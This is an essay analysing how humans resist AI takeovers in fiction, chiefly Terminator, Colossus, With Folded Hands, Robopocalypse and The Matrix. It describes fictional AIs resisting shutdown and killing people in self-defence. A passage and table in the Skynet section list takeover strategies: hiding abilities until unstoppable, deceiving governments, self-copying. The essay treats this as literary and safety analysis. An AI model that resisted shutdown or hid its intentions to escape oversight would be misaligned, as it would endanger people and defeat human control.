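Once the manuscript is gone, fighting has no military purpose for the people in Domin's house. They have no ship to wait for and no project to finish, so holding out a few more minutes matters only to them. Hallemeier keeps piling up furniture and telling himself not to give in. He is refusing to cooperate in his own death, which may be worth something but can't affect the outcome. Alquist, who does affect the outcome, won't fire a shot. The robots let him live because they have a use for him, but when they finally need something that only a human could have known, he can't provide it.

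The soldiers of Enduring Victory achieve much more, because their deaths help make a later human race possible, but they believe they are saving themselves and their families. Sobeck and the generals had an obvious reason to lie, since many people might have stopped fighting if they had known that everyone they loved would die anyway. The lie also took away an important choice. Some people might have preferred to spend their last months at home, and some might still have fought for strangers not yet born. General Aaron Herres, who ran the operation, seems to have found the lie hard to live with. According to TV Tropes, he came to believe by the end that armies are evil.

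## The Terminator: a war that humans win

The soldiers in *Horizon Zero Dawn* die to give a later generation a chance, but in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), people fight a military computer called Skynet to save themselves. They have already won when the story begins, and Skynet sends a robot assassin back to 1984 as a last resort. The film and its sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), show only glimpses of the war, so viewers learn about it mostly from characters' descriptions.

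### The war before the first film

In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator tells Sarah Connor and her son John how the war will start. A company called Cyberdyne Systems supplies the US military with computers that fly stealth bombers without crews. The bombers perform perfectly, so Congress funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence from human decision-makers on 4 August 1997. It learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the Terminator says, in dialogue reproduced in the Russian forum post *Пересматривая классику*. Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia. When John asks why it would attack a friendly country, the Terminator says Skynet knows "the Russian counter-attack will eliminate its enemies over here".

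Skynet attacks humanity with two nuclear arsenals by firing American missiles at Russia and counting on Russian commanders to retaliate. This is the cleverest thing it does in either film. Three billion people die that day, according to the sequel's opening narration, which appears in an essay hosted by the digital-art organisation Rhizome. That was about half the world's population in 1997, so billions of people survive the attack.

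Kyle Reese, a soldier who follows the assassin back to 1984 to protect Sarah, tells her what happens next. The website Movie script stuff has a draft of the screenplay that differs from the finished film in some details. In it, Reese says he was born in the ruins and grew up hiding from Hunter-Killers, patrol machines that Skynet's automated factories produce. The machines rounded up most of the survivors and put them in camps "for orderly disposal", keeping some alive to load bodies. Reese shows Sarah the number a laser burned into his arm.

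Then John Connor, Sarah's future son, taught people to storm the camps and smash the machines. By the time Reese left for 1984, they had broken Skynet's defence grid and taken its mainframes. "We'd won," Reese tells a police psychologist. Killing Connor at that point "would make no difference", so Skynet tried to prevent his birth by killing his mother. The resistance captured the laboratory that held the time machine, but the Terminator had already gone through. Booker Horror's *The Terminator (Director James Cameron, 1984)* notes that the opening scene takes place in Los Angeles in 2029, after decades of fighting. By the sequel's dates, people took thirty-two years to win.

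### Why Skynet attacks

Skynet's makers wanted a machine that would identify enemies abroad. According to Reese, it "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and then decided on extermination "in a microsecond".

Reese was born after the attack, so he is repeating what others told him. In the draft, he mentions no attempt to switch Skynet off, so it seems to attack because of what people might do. In *Terminator 2*, people do try to switch it off and Skynet retaliates. This makes the attack closer to ordinary self-defence, but both accounts explain it by danger to Skynet, and neither mentions hatred. This fits instrumental convergence, since even a Skynet that cared only about its assigned task would have a reason to protect itself. The films never reveal whether it still cares about that task.

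Skynet responds to a few frightened operators by trying to exterminate humanity, which looks like a wild overreaction. Killing three billion people gives every survivor a reason to destroy it, so its belief that all people are a threat becomes true.

The computer's original motive was contempt for humans. In *Terminator*, a prose outline for the first film, Cameron (1982) has it decide "to have done with the folly that was Man" and create real order and intelligence on the planet. He describes humans as "obsolete" from its point of view and calls the machines' regime a "cybernetic Reich". In the later screenplay, the computer instead judges humans to be dangerous, but the camps remain, which may be why they fit the new motive rather badly. The numbers on prisoners' arms recall the Nazi genocide, whose perpetrators thought their victims unfit to live. A machine concerned only with its own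 safety would have less reason to take prisoners before killing them, unless it needed their labour.

A computer scientist who checked the sequel's script for technical errors while working at Apple also interprets Skynet as defending itself. In an essay on the website Shinyverse, he finds it hard to imagine that a machine trained in ruthless logic to fly bombers and run a defence system would not protect itself ruthlessly. But logic alone would not be enough, because Skynet also needs a goal that a shutdown would keep it from achieving.

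### A superior mind with an ordinary army

Reese calls Skynet "a new order of intelligence", but the war he describes is mostly old-fashioned. In Cameron's outline, tracked machines with searchlights and gun turrets move through the ruins while people hide underground with laser rifles, shotguns and sharp sticks. Skynet's most ingenious weapon in this phase is the Terminator, a robot covered in living flesh that can walk into a shelter before it starts shooting. People post dogs at the entrances because dogs can tell Terminators from humans. Reese says that an earlier model had rubber skin and was easy to spot, so Skynet does learn from failure, but it uses what it learns to build better infantry.

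The assassin's methods in 1984 are just as crude. It looks up every Sarah Connor in the telephone directory and starts killing them one by one. Reese explains that Skynet knows only her name and her city, because most official records were lost in the nuclear war. Skynet started that war and so destroyed records it would later need, a mistake similar to that of Čapek's robots, who killed the people who might have known the formula they needed.

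In the first two films, Skynet fails to use several advantages that a machine of its supposed intelligence might have.

| Possible advantage | What Skynet does |
|---|---|
| Hiding its abilities until nobody can stop it | Its operators notice the change and try to switch it off |
| Deceiving whole governments or populations | Its machines impersonate individuals, such as a police officer on the radio |
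| Recruiting people or turning them against one another | It treats everyone as an enemy and offers no terms |
| Copying itself widely | It depends on mainframes that people can capture |
| Using weapons that work on whole populations | After the nuclear strike, it relies on patrols, camps and assassins |
| Making the world unliveable for people, since machines don't need food or clean air | It leaves survivors enough to live on for decades |

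Skynet would probably have benefited most from hiding its intentions. If it had seemed obedient for another ten years, people might have connected it to far more factories and robots, and it could have attacked when they had no means of recovering.

TV Tropes' *YMMV / Terminator* suggests a reason why Skynet doesn't make more efficient weapons in the first film. Skynet had practically won until Connor appeared, and by the time it understood the danger, it no longer had the infrastructure or resources to make them. This is reasonable, since a nuclear attack on cities also destroys industry. The same page points out that this explanation works less well for the later films, where Skynet has microscopic machines and Terminators that can explode like nuclear bombs but still concentrates on making strong humanoid soldiers. When it finally invents microscopic machines that can infect people, it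 puts them in a Terminator that can infect only one person at a time.

*Terminator 2* has material for a better excuse. Terminators have processors that can learn, but Skynet can restrict this by setting a switch to "read only". The script consultant suggests that soldiers who became self-aware might want to survive and turn on Skynet, as Skynet turned on people. He also suggests that the switch is physical so that a computer virus can't flip it. On this interpretation, Skynet keeps its soldiers stupid because it fears they would become misaligned. That would explain why the soldiers fight badly, but not why the strategy is poor, because Skynet has no reason to limit its own planning.

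The later film *Terminator Salvation* (2009) shows how Skynet could defeat the resistance with better planning. Skynet leaks a signal that supposedly shuts down its machines. When the resistance's commanders transmit it from their submarine, a Hunter-Killer follows the signal and kills them. Most other units survive only because Connor has persuaded them to hold back.

The rules of time travel also help the humans. Only living things, or metal enclosed in living tissue, can travel through time, so neither Reese nor the Terminator can bring a weapon from the future. The Terminator fights its way through a police station with thirty officers inside, but it is a single machine, with no factory to replace it. Sarah crushes it in a hydraulic press at the end of the film.

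### Four versions of the enemy

The resistance in the first film wins on the battlefield, which is hard to believe if Skynet's factories can replace its losses. People would have to destroy machines faster than the factories could make them, as in the war against Faro's swarm. Reese's mention of the grid and the mainframes suggests another way to win. If these are a *single point of failure*, meaning one part whose destruction stops the whole machine or army, people don't have to defeat every Hunter-Killer. This assumption fails in the comic book *The Terminator: Tempest*. Resistance fighters destroy Skynet's master control and expect the network to collapse, but its separate complexes need no leader, can't surrender, and keep fighting.

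Skynet makes the same assumption about its opponents. It thinks the resistance will fail without John Connor. Reese gives this belief some support by crediting one man with saving humanity.

*Terminator 2* moves the fight back to a time before Skynet exists. Cameron had considered this in his 1982 outline, where Sarah finds the computer's likely maker, Cyber Dynamics, in a telephone directory and decides to wreck its plant and burn its files. Reese objects that this isn't his mission. In the sequel, Sarah goes to kill Miles Dyson, the engineer whose processor will lead to Skynet, but can't bring herself to shoot him. Dyson then helps her, John and the reprogrammed Terminator destroy his laboratory, and dies in the raid.

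This is Butler's strategy of acting while people are still stronger, and it makes resistance much more plausible because the raiders have to defeat security guards and police rather than a superintelligence. But the story removes two of the difficulties that Butler's plan would face in reality. Dyson has a machine from the future in front of him, while Butler's professor had to persuade his country with only a forecast. SlashFilm's *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* dismisses Dyson's question "How were we supposed to know?" as feeble, but it is a fair question for an engineer who has not been shown a machine from the future. The raiders also have only one laboratory to destroy, because Dyson has been copying a chip and an arm from the first Terminator, and nobody else has anything like them.

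Dyson's dependence on the chip is puzzling because it means Skynet sent back the machine that led to its own creation. The script consultant speculates that in an earlier version of history, ordinary science produced thinking machines more slowly. If so, the raid would only delay them.

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), which Cameron didn't direct, presents much the same view. Another developer obtains Cyberdyne's patents and builds Skynet for the US military. Skynet spreads across the internet disguised as a virus, and officers then give it the access it needs by asking it to remove the infection. John Connor and his future wife, Kate Brewster, race to a mountain base that the military built to withstand nuclear war, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3*. They hope to destroy Skynet's core but find it has none, because it runs on thousands of computers around the world.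 They can only shelter in the base while the missiles fall.

Unlike the earlier Skynet, this one deceives people and copies itself, and nobody can switch it off in one place. A victory like the one Reese described is much less believable, because people would have to remove the software from every machine that holds it. The film doesn't explore a weakness of this version, which is that a nuclear war would destroy many of the computers, power stations and cables it depends on. Skynet would have a strong reason to keep civilisation running, at least until it could maintain its own equipment.

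*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores the third, fourth and fifth films. In its timeline, the raid on Cyberdyne prevents Skynet from being created, but people later build a different AI, Legion, for cyberwarfare, and it starts its own war. Sarah has therefore only delayed a war with machines. Destroying one project doesn't end the demand for military AI, so a resistance that relied on prevention would have to keep finding and stopping new projects.

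Humanity is harder to defeat in *Dark Fate* in one respect, because it does not depend on John Connor to lead the resistance. A Terminator that Skynet had sent back earlier kills Connor in 1998, but Daniella Ramos leads the resistance in the new future. This makes resistance more plausible than in the first film, where the survival of the species seems to depend on the birth of one child.

### Robopocalypse: winning with the help of robots

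In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), people also defeat a powerful AI, but with help. The AI, Archos, tells its creator that it has made humans obsolete and that it wants to study life. When he tries to destroy it, it removes the oxygen from his sealed laboratory. Archos is more patient than Skynet. It first arranges isolated robot attacks to see how people will respond, then waits months before sending cars, planes and lifts to kill people everywhere at once.

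The survivors wreck roads and buildings to make movement harder for the robots. On a reservation of the Osage Nation, they capture walking scout robots and reprogram them. A teenager destroys the British Telecom Tower, which Archos has been using to jam satellite communications, so scattered groups can share what they know. In one of its labour camps, Archos makes the mistake of replacing the eyes of a girl called Mathilda Perez with implants. She discovers that they let her see inside machines and control them.

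The most important help comes from the robots. Takeo Nomura, a Japanese repairman, frees his android companion Mikiko from Archos's control, and she transmits a signal that frees others. Near the end of the war, robotic parasites trap the main human squad. The parasites take over dead bodies but can't harm the free androids, who go on without the humans and storm Archos's bunker in Alaska while Mathilda advises them by radio. One of the androids, Nine Oh Two, disables the antenna Archos uses to run its armies and then destroys its mainframe.

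The androids' revolt in *Robopocalypse* is what the script consultant thought Skynet might fear from its own soldiers. It makes the human victory easier to believe because people gain allies with the machines' strengths. Their survival still depends on Archos having only one antenna and one mainframe, and on some of the androids choosing to help the people they could have replaced.

### Cameron on real AI

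According to SlashFilm, Cameron told CTV News in 2023 that the weaponisation of AI was "the biggest danger" and added, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." He also said that year that he wanted to make another *Terminator* film and focus it on AI. Many people dispute his premise that the films resemble the real danger. His warning best fits the decision in the story to let a computer control weapons, which doesn't require Skynet to be a superintelligence.

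In 2024, Cameron joined the board of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He later said on the podcast *Boz to the Future* that this had more to do with "understanding the space" than with embracing the technology. SlashFilm treats the explanation as an excuse and accuses him of siding against artists. This differs from Cameron's own complaint in 2023, which was about AI weapons. An image generator is not a weapon, so he can help run Stability AI without contradicting himself.

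## Colossus and With Folded Hands: plotting against a machine that watches everyone

Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, so people lose nothing by fighting it. The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) wants people alive and obedient, and it kills mainly to enforce its orders. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines protect people so thoroughly that people may no longer do anything for themselves. Neither takeover requires a war, and anyone who wants to resist must plot under constant observation.

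### How Colossus takes control

Jones had been a Royal Navy officer in the Second World War. The film of his novel, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), keeps the main plot but changes many details. In both versions, Charles Forbin designs a computer, Colossus, to control America's nuclear weapons. Its supporters like that it has no emotions and that nobody can interfere with it. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains, and in the film it has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. These defences keep out Forbin and the president as well as enemies.

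Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian. The machines ask to be linked, and both governments agree. In the film, the computers begin with simple arithmetic such as 2 × 1 = 2 and quickly reach mathematics that nobody can follow. The two countries' leaders fear that the computers are trading military secrets and cut the connection.

This is the first act of resistance, and it fails within minutes. The machines demand the link back, and when the leaders refuse, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders then give in. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers shoot down both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

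From then on, Colossus and Guardian decide what happens to the world. They can rule because people gave them control of the missiles and kept no way to take it back. They have no robots or factories, and their brilliance at mathematics would matter little if people could ignore them. The governments make resistance harder by lying about the attack, so only a small circle of officials and scientists knows there is anything to resist. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

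### The plots against Colossus

In the film, Forbin flies to Europe to meet secretly with Guardian's designer, Kuprin. Colossus finds out and orders Forbin home. The linked machines no longer need Kuprin, and Soviet agents kill him on their orders to avoid a missile strike on Moscow. Colossus keeps Forbin alive but watches him day and night through cameras and microphones, much as the telescreens watch people in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949).

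Forbin needs a way to talk to his team, so he and a colleague, Cleo Markham, pretend to be lovers. He hopes that Colossus will leave them unobserved in bed, where she can pass on messages. The trick seems to work, and in the film the affair becomes real. But although the plotters can now talk in private, someone still has to carry out their plans in front of the cameras and on equipment that Colossus controls.

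In the film, one of the programmers suggests trying to overload Colossus by feeding it an altered version of an ordinary test program. The attempt fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible executed outside their workplace, orders that their bodies be left there for 24 hours, and names their replacements. The plan depended on outwitting Colossus, where the machine's advantage over humans was greatest, and on Colossus accepting an input it could examine.

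Forbin's own plan is better. Nobody can reach the computer, but he reasons that its only real power is its control of the missiles, which human crews have to service. If the crews disable the warheads, Colossus has nothing to threaten people with. The two governments plan to replace the triggers with fakes over three years. Colossus then orders them to aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, which gives the crews an excuse to work on all the missiles much sooner, and the plotters celebrate.

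This plan is risky because every alteration has to go unnoticed. Suppose crews must alter 1,000 missiles and each alteration has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the plot. The chance that the plot stays secret is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk is five in a thousand, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Even disabling 990 missiles would achieve little, because the computer could still destroy ten cities with the other ten.

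In the film, Colossus reveals during a worldwide broadcast that it has been watching the disarmament all along. It detonates a missile in each country, killing thousands of people so that the rest will "learn by experience". In the novel, Colossus detects the tampering, explodes the altered warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, and Forbin begs the machine to kill him.

### Why the plotters lose

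Surveillance alone might not have defeated Forbin and his fellow conspirators, since people have kept secrets from watchful governments. But conspirators can usually choose to risk only their own lives. Forbin seems willing to die, but the penalty for his plan falls on people in Los Angeles who have never heard of it. Holding hostages also lets Colossus use governments as its police. It can't shoot anyone by itself, but they will do so to save a city.

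A general refusal to work would hurt Colossus, because it wants people to build an even more advanced computer. The site is the Isle of Wight in the novel and Crete in the film, where half a million people would have to leave their homes. But Forbin has less to bargain with than Busman had in *R.U.R.* Colossus has already shown that it can replace a programmer who refuses to work, and it can punish a country that refuses by destroying one city at a time.

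In the film, Colossus hurts the plotters most by waiting. They take the lack of punishment as a sign that it hasn't noticed them, but they would also go unpunished if it knew everything and had chosen to wait. Waiting carries little risk for Colossus as long as enough missiles still work. In the meantime it can learn who is involved, while the plotters put all their effort into a plan it can stop at any time. The broadcast then gives it the largest possible audience for the punishment. Colossus also leaves people with much more to lose than Skynet does.

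### Machines that only want to help

Williamson's story first appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household robots in the small town of Two Rivers. A competitor opens a shop there, staffed entirely by small, graceful black machines called humanoids. Their motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." A single brain on the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away, controls every humanoid through "rhodomagnetics", a fictional force that acts instantly at any distance. All the humanoids know whatever one of them learns, and nobody can turn one against another.

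The humanoids conquer the town in about a day by offering a better product, through the competitive pressure that Butler's professor feared. The morning after Underhill first sees them, one is waiting in his office. It asks him to sign over his property in return for its service and tells him he has no real choice. When he storms round the desk, it stands still, and he badly wants to hit it but sees that it would be futile. Later that day, he finds humanoids serving at the drugstore, driving trucks and directing traffic. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, refuses to lend Underhill any more money.

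The humanoids insist that they can't injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to someone else. They therefore forbid whatever they consider dangerous, starting with driving. As the story goes on, they scrutinise everything people do, prevent suicide, and operate on the brains of those who resist so that they can be happy too.

Five years earlier, in the same magazine, Isaac Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, written for a prize that the story won in 2018, points out that Williamson looked at Asimov's helpful robots from a different angle rather than returning to the older theme of hostile ones. A robot that must prevent all harm has a reason to supervise everyone all the time, and this duty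 will often conflict with obedience. The humanoids always give priority to protection, even though their motto puts obedience first. When Underhill says he prefers to take care of himself, one of them replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible.

Williamson traced the feeling behind the story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother, afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, kept him in a crib for too long. In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), he recalls feeling trapped by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". The humanoids put Underhill in a similar position, since he can't accuse them of wishing him ill.

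### The inventor's attack

Underhill's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discovery of rhodomagnetics had led to a war that destroyed his planet. In his grief, he built machines to protect people and made sure nobody could ever take control of them and misuse them. Forbin's employers made Colossus impregnable for a similar reason. In both stories, the makers feared other people more than they feared the machine, so they gave up their own power to correct it.

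Sledge has been running from the humanoids for nearly fifty years. He came to Two Rivers to finish a weapon in secret and expected to pay for it with royalties from his patents. But the humanoids close down business in the capital, and his lawyers return what little is left of his deposit. The takeover has ruined the resistance financially before the humanoids start looking for it. Underhill helps by refusing to take Sledge's rent.

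The two men aim a rhodomagnetic beam at the central brain on Wing IV, because destroying it would stop every humanoid on every planet. People win this way in *Robopocalypse*, but here the beam fails. Sledge designed the machine to survive attacks by people like him, and it has had decades to improve on his work.

Instead of punishing him, the humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of his past. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary of *With Folded Hands*, they explain that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. He can't become a martyr, because to everyone else he appears to have been ill and recovered. Underhill, who knows the explanation is false, rides home in a car driven by a humanoid and sits with his hands folded, since there is nothing left for him to do.

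| | Colossus | The humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Preventing war | Protecting people and making them happy |
| Means of control | Threats to destroy cities | Free service, then supervision of every activity |
| Treatment of rebels | Public execution, or a missile on people who weren't involved | Brain surgery |
| Need for human labour | High, for building, maintenance and killing | None |
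| Weakness that people attack | The missiles | The central brain |

### New weapons in the sequels

Both authors later wrote sequels in which people have new ways to fight. In Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years after the takeover, people defeat the computer with help from Mars. The third book, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), reveals that the Martians wanted Colossus out of the way so that they could take half of the Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. People couldn't beat Colossus alone, so they had accepted help from an ally they had no means of resisting, and they had lost the one defender that might have stood up to the Martians.

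In Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1949), which has a different setting and inventor, people turn to telepathy and other mental powers. These might get around some of the humanoids' advantages, since a telepath doesn't need a workshop, money or a private room. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, is usually credited with an ending in which such powers defeat the machines.

Williamson's recollections support part of this. He told McCaffery that he wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell. After accepting the story, Campbell suggested that he look into the work of Joseph Rhine, who was testing people for psychic abilities at Duke University. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was half convinced for a few days. When McCaffery asked whether the defeat of the humanoids by mental powers was Campbell's idea, Williamson agreed that it was. He had planned almost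 the opposite ending, in which the humanoids would acquire these powers and use them to brainwash humanity, and people who had been made to think they were happy would narrate the tragic outcome.

This is Williamson's own memory, in the mid-1980s, of events in the late 1940s, and he describes Campbell making suggestions rather than giving orders. In a 1983 interview in *Wonder's Child*, Tibbetts recorded him saying only that Campbell had wanted a sequel and that "for various reasons" it had an ambiguous ending. Campbell seems to have given people a new weapon but not a clear victory, and it is doubtful that the humanoids lose. Williamson told McCaffery that he had seen reviews in perhaps fifty newspapers and that no two reviewers understood the ending the same way. He told Tibbetts that the humanoids drug people into a childlike state and intend to carry the Prime Directive to other galaxies,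 which doesn't sound like a defeat.

Williamson thought the original story made the point more effectively. His abandoned ending suggests that the new weapon, mental powers, didn't help much because machines that learn faster than people may be able to learn to use them too. He tried to work out an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

### Whether obedience is a defeat

Both stories clearly describe an AI takeover. It is less obvious that people are worse off, and each machine argues that they are not.

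Colossus points out that its makers told it to prevent war and that it has done so. In the film it offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead", and promises that a world without war will reach new heights. It also tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion and that people are better off under its domination than under one another's. Its argument has some merit. Before Colossus, a few leaders could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone in the cities they put at risk. If such a war was likely, a computer that killed thousands of people to prevent it may have saved many more. But people can outlive or replace a bad leader, and they can't outlive or replace Colossus. They also have only its word that it will keep using its power for their benefit.

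Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to regard it with love. Forbin answers "Never!", and the film ends with him defiant, but the novel adds a doubtful "Never?" He might change his mind because life improves, or because people who can't escape a ruler have a strong reason to find something to admire in it. Until then he can obey Colossus without agreeing with it. That is a setback but perhaps not a final defeat, because someone who still objects may act if circumstances change, as some people do in the first sequel.

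The humanoids do not allow even private objections. They claim to have eliminated unhappiness on many planets, and Sledge would now agree. His agreement is worthless as evidence, because they produced it by surgery and could do the same to anyone. Their idea of happiness also leaves out much of what Underhill enjoys. Early in the story he whistles while mending a sagging screen door. He once hoped to build power plants, and his daughter is taking music lessons. A humanoid could do the repairs more safely and probably play the music better, but he and his daughter would lose what they get from doing these things themselves.

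Williamson called the humanoids a metaphor for society in his interview with Tibbetts, and he agreed with McCaffery that they could stand for any protection that becomes a constraint, even a seat belt. But he also told McCaffery that every society has to limit what individuals do, and that total freedom can be as destructive as total control. The humanoids in his story make some good arguments too. Underhill, upset about his business, drives through a stop light into cross traffic. A humanoid catches up with him, politely explains that he is endangering human life, and tells him that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

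## The Matrix and its debt to dystopian fiction

Underhill knows that the humanoids rule him, but in Lana and Lilly Wachowski's film *The Matrix* (1999), nearly everyone lives under the control of machines without knowing it. The film and its sequels have much in common with *dystopian fiction*, which is about societies organised so that their members are unfree, often without knowing it. The resemblances include a ruler that wants its subjects alive and cares what they believe. In the films, these concerns give people most of their chances to resist.

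### The war and the simulated world

The hero, a programmer called Thomas Anderson, works at night as a hacker under the name Neo. A rebel captain, Morpheus, offers him a blue pill that will return him to his ordinary life or a red one that will show him the truth. Neo takes the red pill and wakes up in a pod with cables running into his body, surrounded by countless other people in pods. He had thought the year was 1999. Morpheus tells him it is closer to 2199, though nobody is certain.

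In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus explains that people created AI early in the twenty-first century and a war followed. He doesn't know who struck first, but he knows that people "scorched the sky" because the machines ran on solar power and people thought the machines couldn't survive without it. The machines turned to human bodies for power instead. They now grow people in fields, feed the liquefied dead to the living, and keep their captives quiet with the Matrix, a simulation of life at the end of the twentieth century sent directly to the brain. *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of animated shorts, adds to this history and puts most of the blame on people, who attack a country founded by exiled robots.

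Blocking out the sun was reasonable in one respect, since every machine needed power. But people needed sunlight too, and the machines found another source of power. If Morpheus is right, people's most drastic attempt to win the war also gave the machines a reason to enslave them.

The free humans live in Zion, a city deep underground, where the earth is still warm. Its hovercraft crews use a pirate signal to enter the Matrix and look for people to free. The crews can learn a martial art in hours by loading it into their brains, but anyone who dies in the simulation also dies outside it. Their main opponents inside are the Agents, programs that can punch through concrete and dodge bullets. Morpheus believes that Neo can beat them. MovieQuotesandMore's *Best Quotes from The Matrix Movies* quotes him as saying that the Agents' strength and speed are "still based in a world built on rules",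 and that Neo will learn to break those rules. The machines far exceed Zion in numbers and production, but inside the simulation neither advantage matters much against a few gifted people.

### Why people make a poor power source

Morpheus tells Neo that the human body produces more electricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 British thermal units (BTUs) of heat. These figures are not enough to work out how much power the machines get, because voltage is not a measure of energy and Morpheus does not say how long the body takes to produce the heat. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, or 341 BTUs an hour, and would take about three days to produce 25,000.

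Research on powering small devices from the body supports the figure of 100 watts. *Energy Solutions for Wearable Sensors* gives a maximum of 58.2 watts of waste heat per square metre at rest, which comes to about 105 watts for an adult with 1.8 square metres of skin. According to *Biomechanical energy harvesting from human motion*, an average person uses 1.07 × 10⁷ joules a day, or about 124 watts, which is a little higher because most people move around. *Applications of nanotechnology in smart textile industry* gives a range of 100 to 525 watts, and people lying in pods would be near the bottom.

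All the energy a human body gives off comes from food. At 100 watts, a person gives off 8.64 million joules a day, or about 2,070 kilocalories, roughly what an inactive adult eats. The machines therefore have to put in at least as much energy as they get out, and they would get more by burning the food directly.

They would also lose most of the heat in converting it to electricity. An engine can only get work from heat as it flows from a warmer object to a cooler one, and the smaller the temperature difference, the less work it can get. *Energy harvesting for the implantable biomedical devices* puts the theoretical limit at 1.6% for a difference of five degrees Celsius, and reports that the best thermoelectric materials reach about 17% of that limit when the difference is small.

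| Stage | Power per person |
|---|---|
| Energy supplied as food | about 100 watts |
| Heat given off by the body | about 100 watts |
| Electricity from a perfect engine, five-degree difference | 1.6 watts |
| Electricity from the best thermoelectric materials | about 0.3 watts |

With a perfect engine, a billion people would supply 1.6 billion watts, about as much as one very large nuclear reactor, while eating 100 billion watts' worth of food. A world without sunshine would presumably be colder, which would help. If the bodies were at 35°C and their surroundings at freezing point, the limit on efficiency would rise to about 11%, but the machines would still lose nearly nine-tenths of the energy they put in.

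Feeding the dead to the living would supply very little of the food they need. According to the paper on human motion, a day's energy is equivalent to 0.2 kilograms of body fat, so a corpse with 15 kilograms of fat would feed one person for about 75 days, and the rest of the body might add a few weeks. Someone who lives to seventy needs food for more than 25,000 days.

Morpheus adds that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion". That makes the human fields pointless, because a working fusion reactor could power the machines without them. In *Re: Matrix*, a mailing-list post anticipating a possible sequel, Yudkowsky thought this remark ruined every attempt to rescue the plot, unless Morpheus is wrong about physics because he went to school in the Matrix. This explanation is clever, but it would excuse any mistake in the film. Yudkowsky preferred that the sequel drop the battery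 idea and treat the Matrix as a deranged attempt to obey some Asimov-style law about preserving civilisation. The machines would then resemble Williamson's humanoids.

### The story about brains as processors

Many fans believe the Wachowskis first meant the machines to use human brains as computer processors, and that the studio made them change this because audiences wouldn't understand it. Game Rant treats the studio's role as a rumour and says nobody has definitively explained the supposed change. Some fans who repeat the story cite an early script, while others admit they believe it because it makes a better film. In *The Matrix: What's the Deal with That?*, a discussion on Physics Forums, one contributor proposes a similar idea as his own fix for the plot. He suggests that the machines run on fusion, have lied to Morpheus, and keep people conscious because so many linked minds make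 the ultimate computer. People could easily have invented the idea more than once, so its popularity is poor evidence of what the script said.

Better evidence comes from Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath", which he wrote for the film's website after reading a script. Its machines use people's brains for computing. Gaiman may have found this idea in the script, or he may have noticed the problem with batteries and fixed it himself, so the earlier version is possible but unproven.

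Humans would make more sense as processors than as batteries. A brain runs on about 20 watts and does things that computers in 1999 could not. But machines able to simulate a world for billions of people already have enormous computing power, and it isn't obvious what they would gain from brains occupied with ordinary simulated lives. The change would improve the film's physics but wouldn't affect its plot much, since the machines need living people in both versions.

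### What the machines' need does for the plot

Skynet has no lasting use for people, so it is hard to explain why it leaves any alive for thirty-two years. The Wachowskis avoid this difficulty because their machines can kill any particular rebel but can't exterminate humanity without shutting down their own power supply. The machines also keep Zion's billions of potential recruits healthy.

The machines also need people to accept the simulation. In *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, Agent Smith recalls that nobody suffered in the first Matrix, and that it was a disaster because no one would accept the program. A rebellion can therefore hurt the machines by telling people the truth, which would not work against Skynet.

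The battery idea doesn't explain why the machines need a simulation. An unconscious person gives off almost as much heat as someone who believes he is at work, so machines that needed only heat could keep everyone unconscious and avoid a rebellion. The fan's version, in which the machines need thinking brains, explains the simulation better than the film does.

In the second film, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo tells the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, that the machines can't survive without humans. The Architect answers, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept." Fandom's *Architect* places the line in this exchange, and Movie Mistakes lists it among the film's quotations. He may be bluffing, but if he isn't, the machines could do without the people in the pods, whose usefulness protects them only while it outweighs the trouble they cause.

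### A rebellion that the machines planned

The Architect also explains why Zion has survived. After the perfect Matrix failed, he built one with the violence and misery of real history, and that failed too. Another program discovered that people would accept the simulation if they had a choice, even one they were only unconsciously aware of. According to The Matrix 101, a fan guide, more than 99% then accepted it. The others would destabilize the system if they stayed, so the machines let them leave. They gather in Zion, believing they are free.

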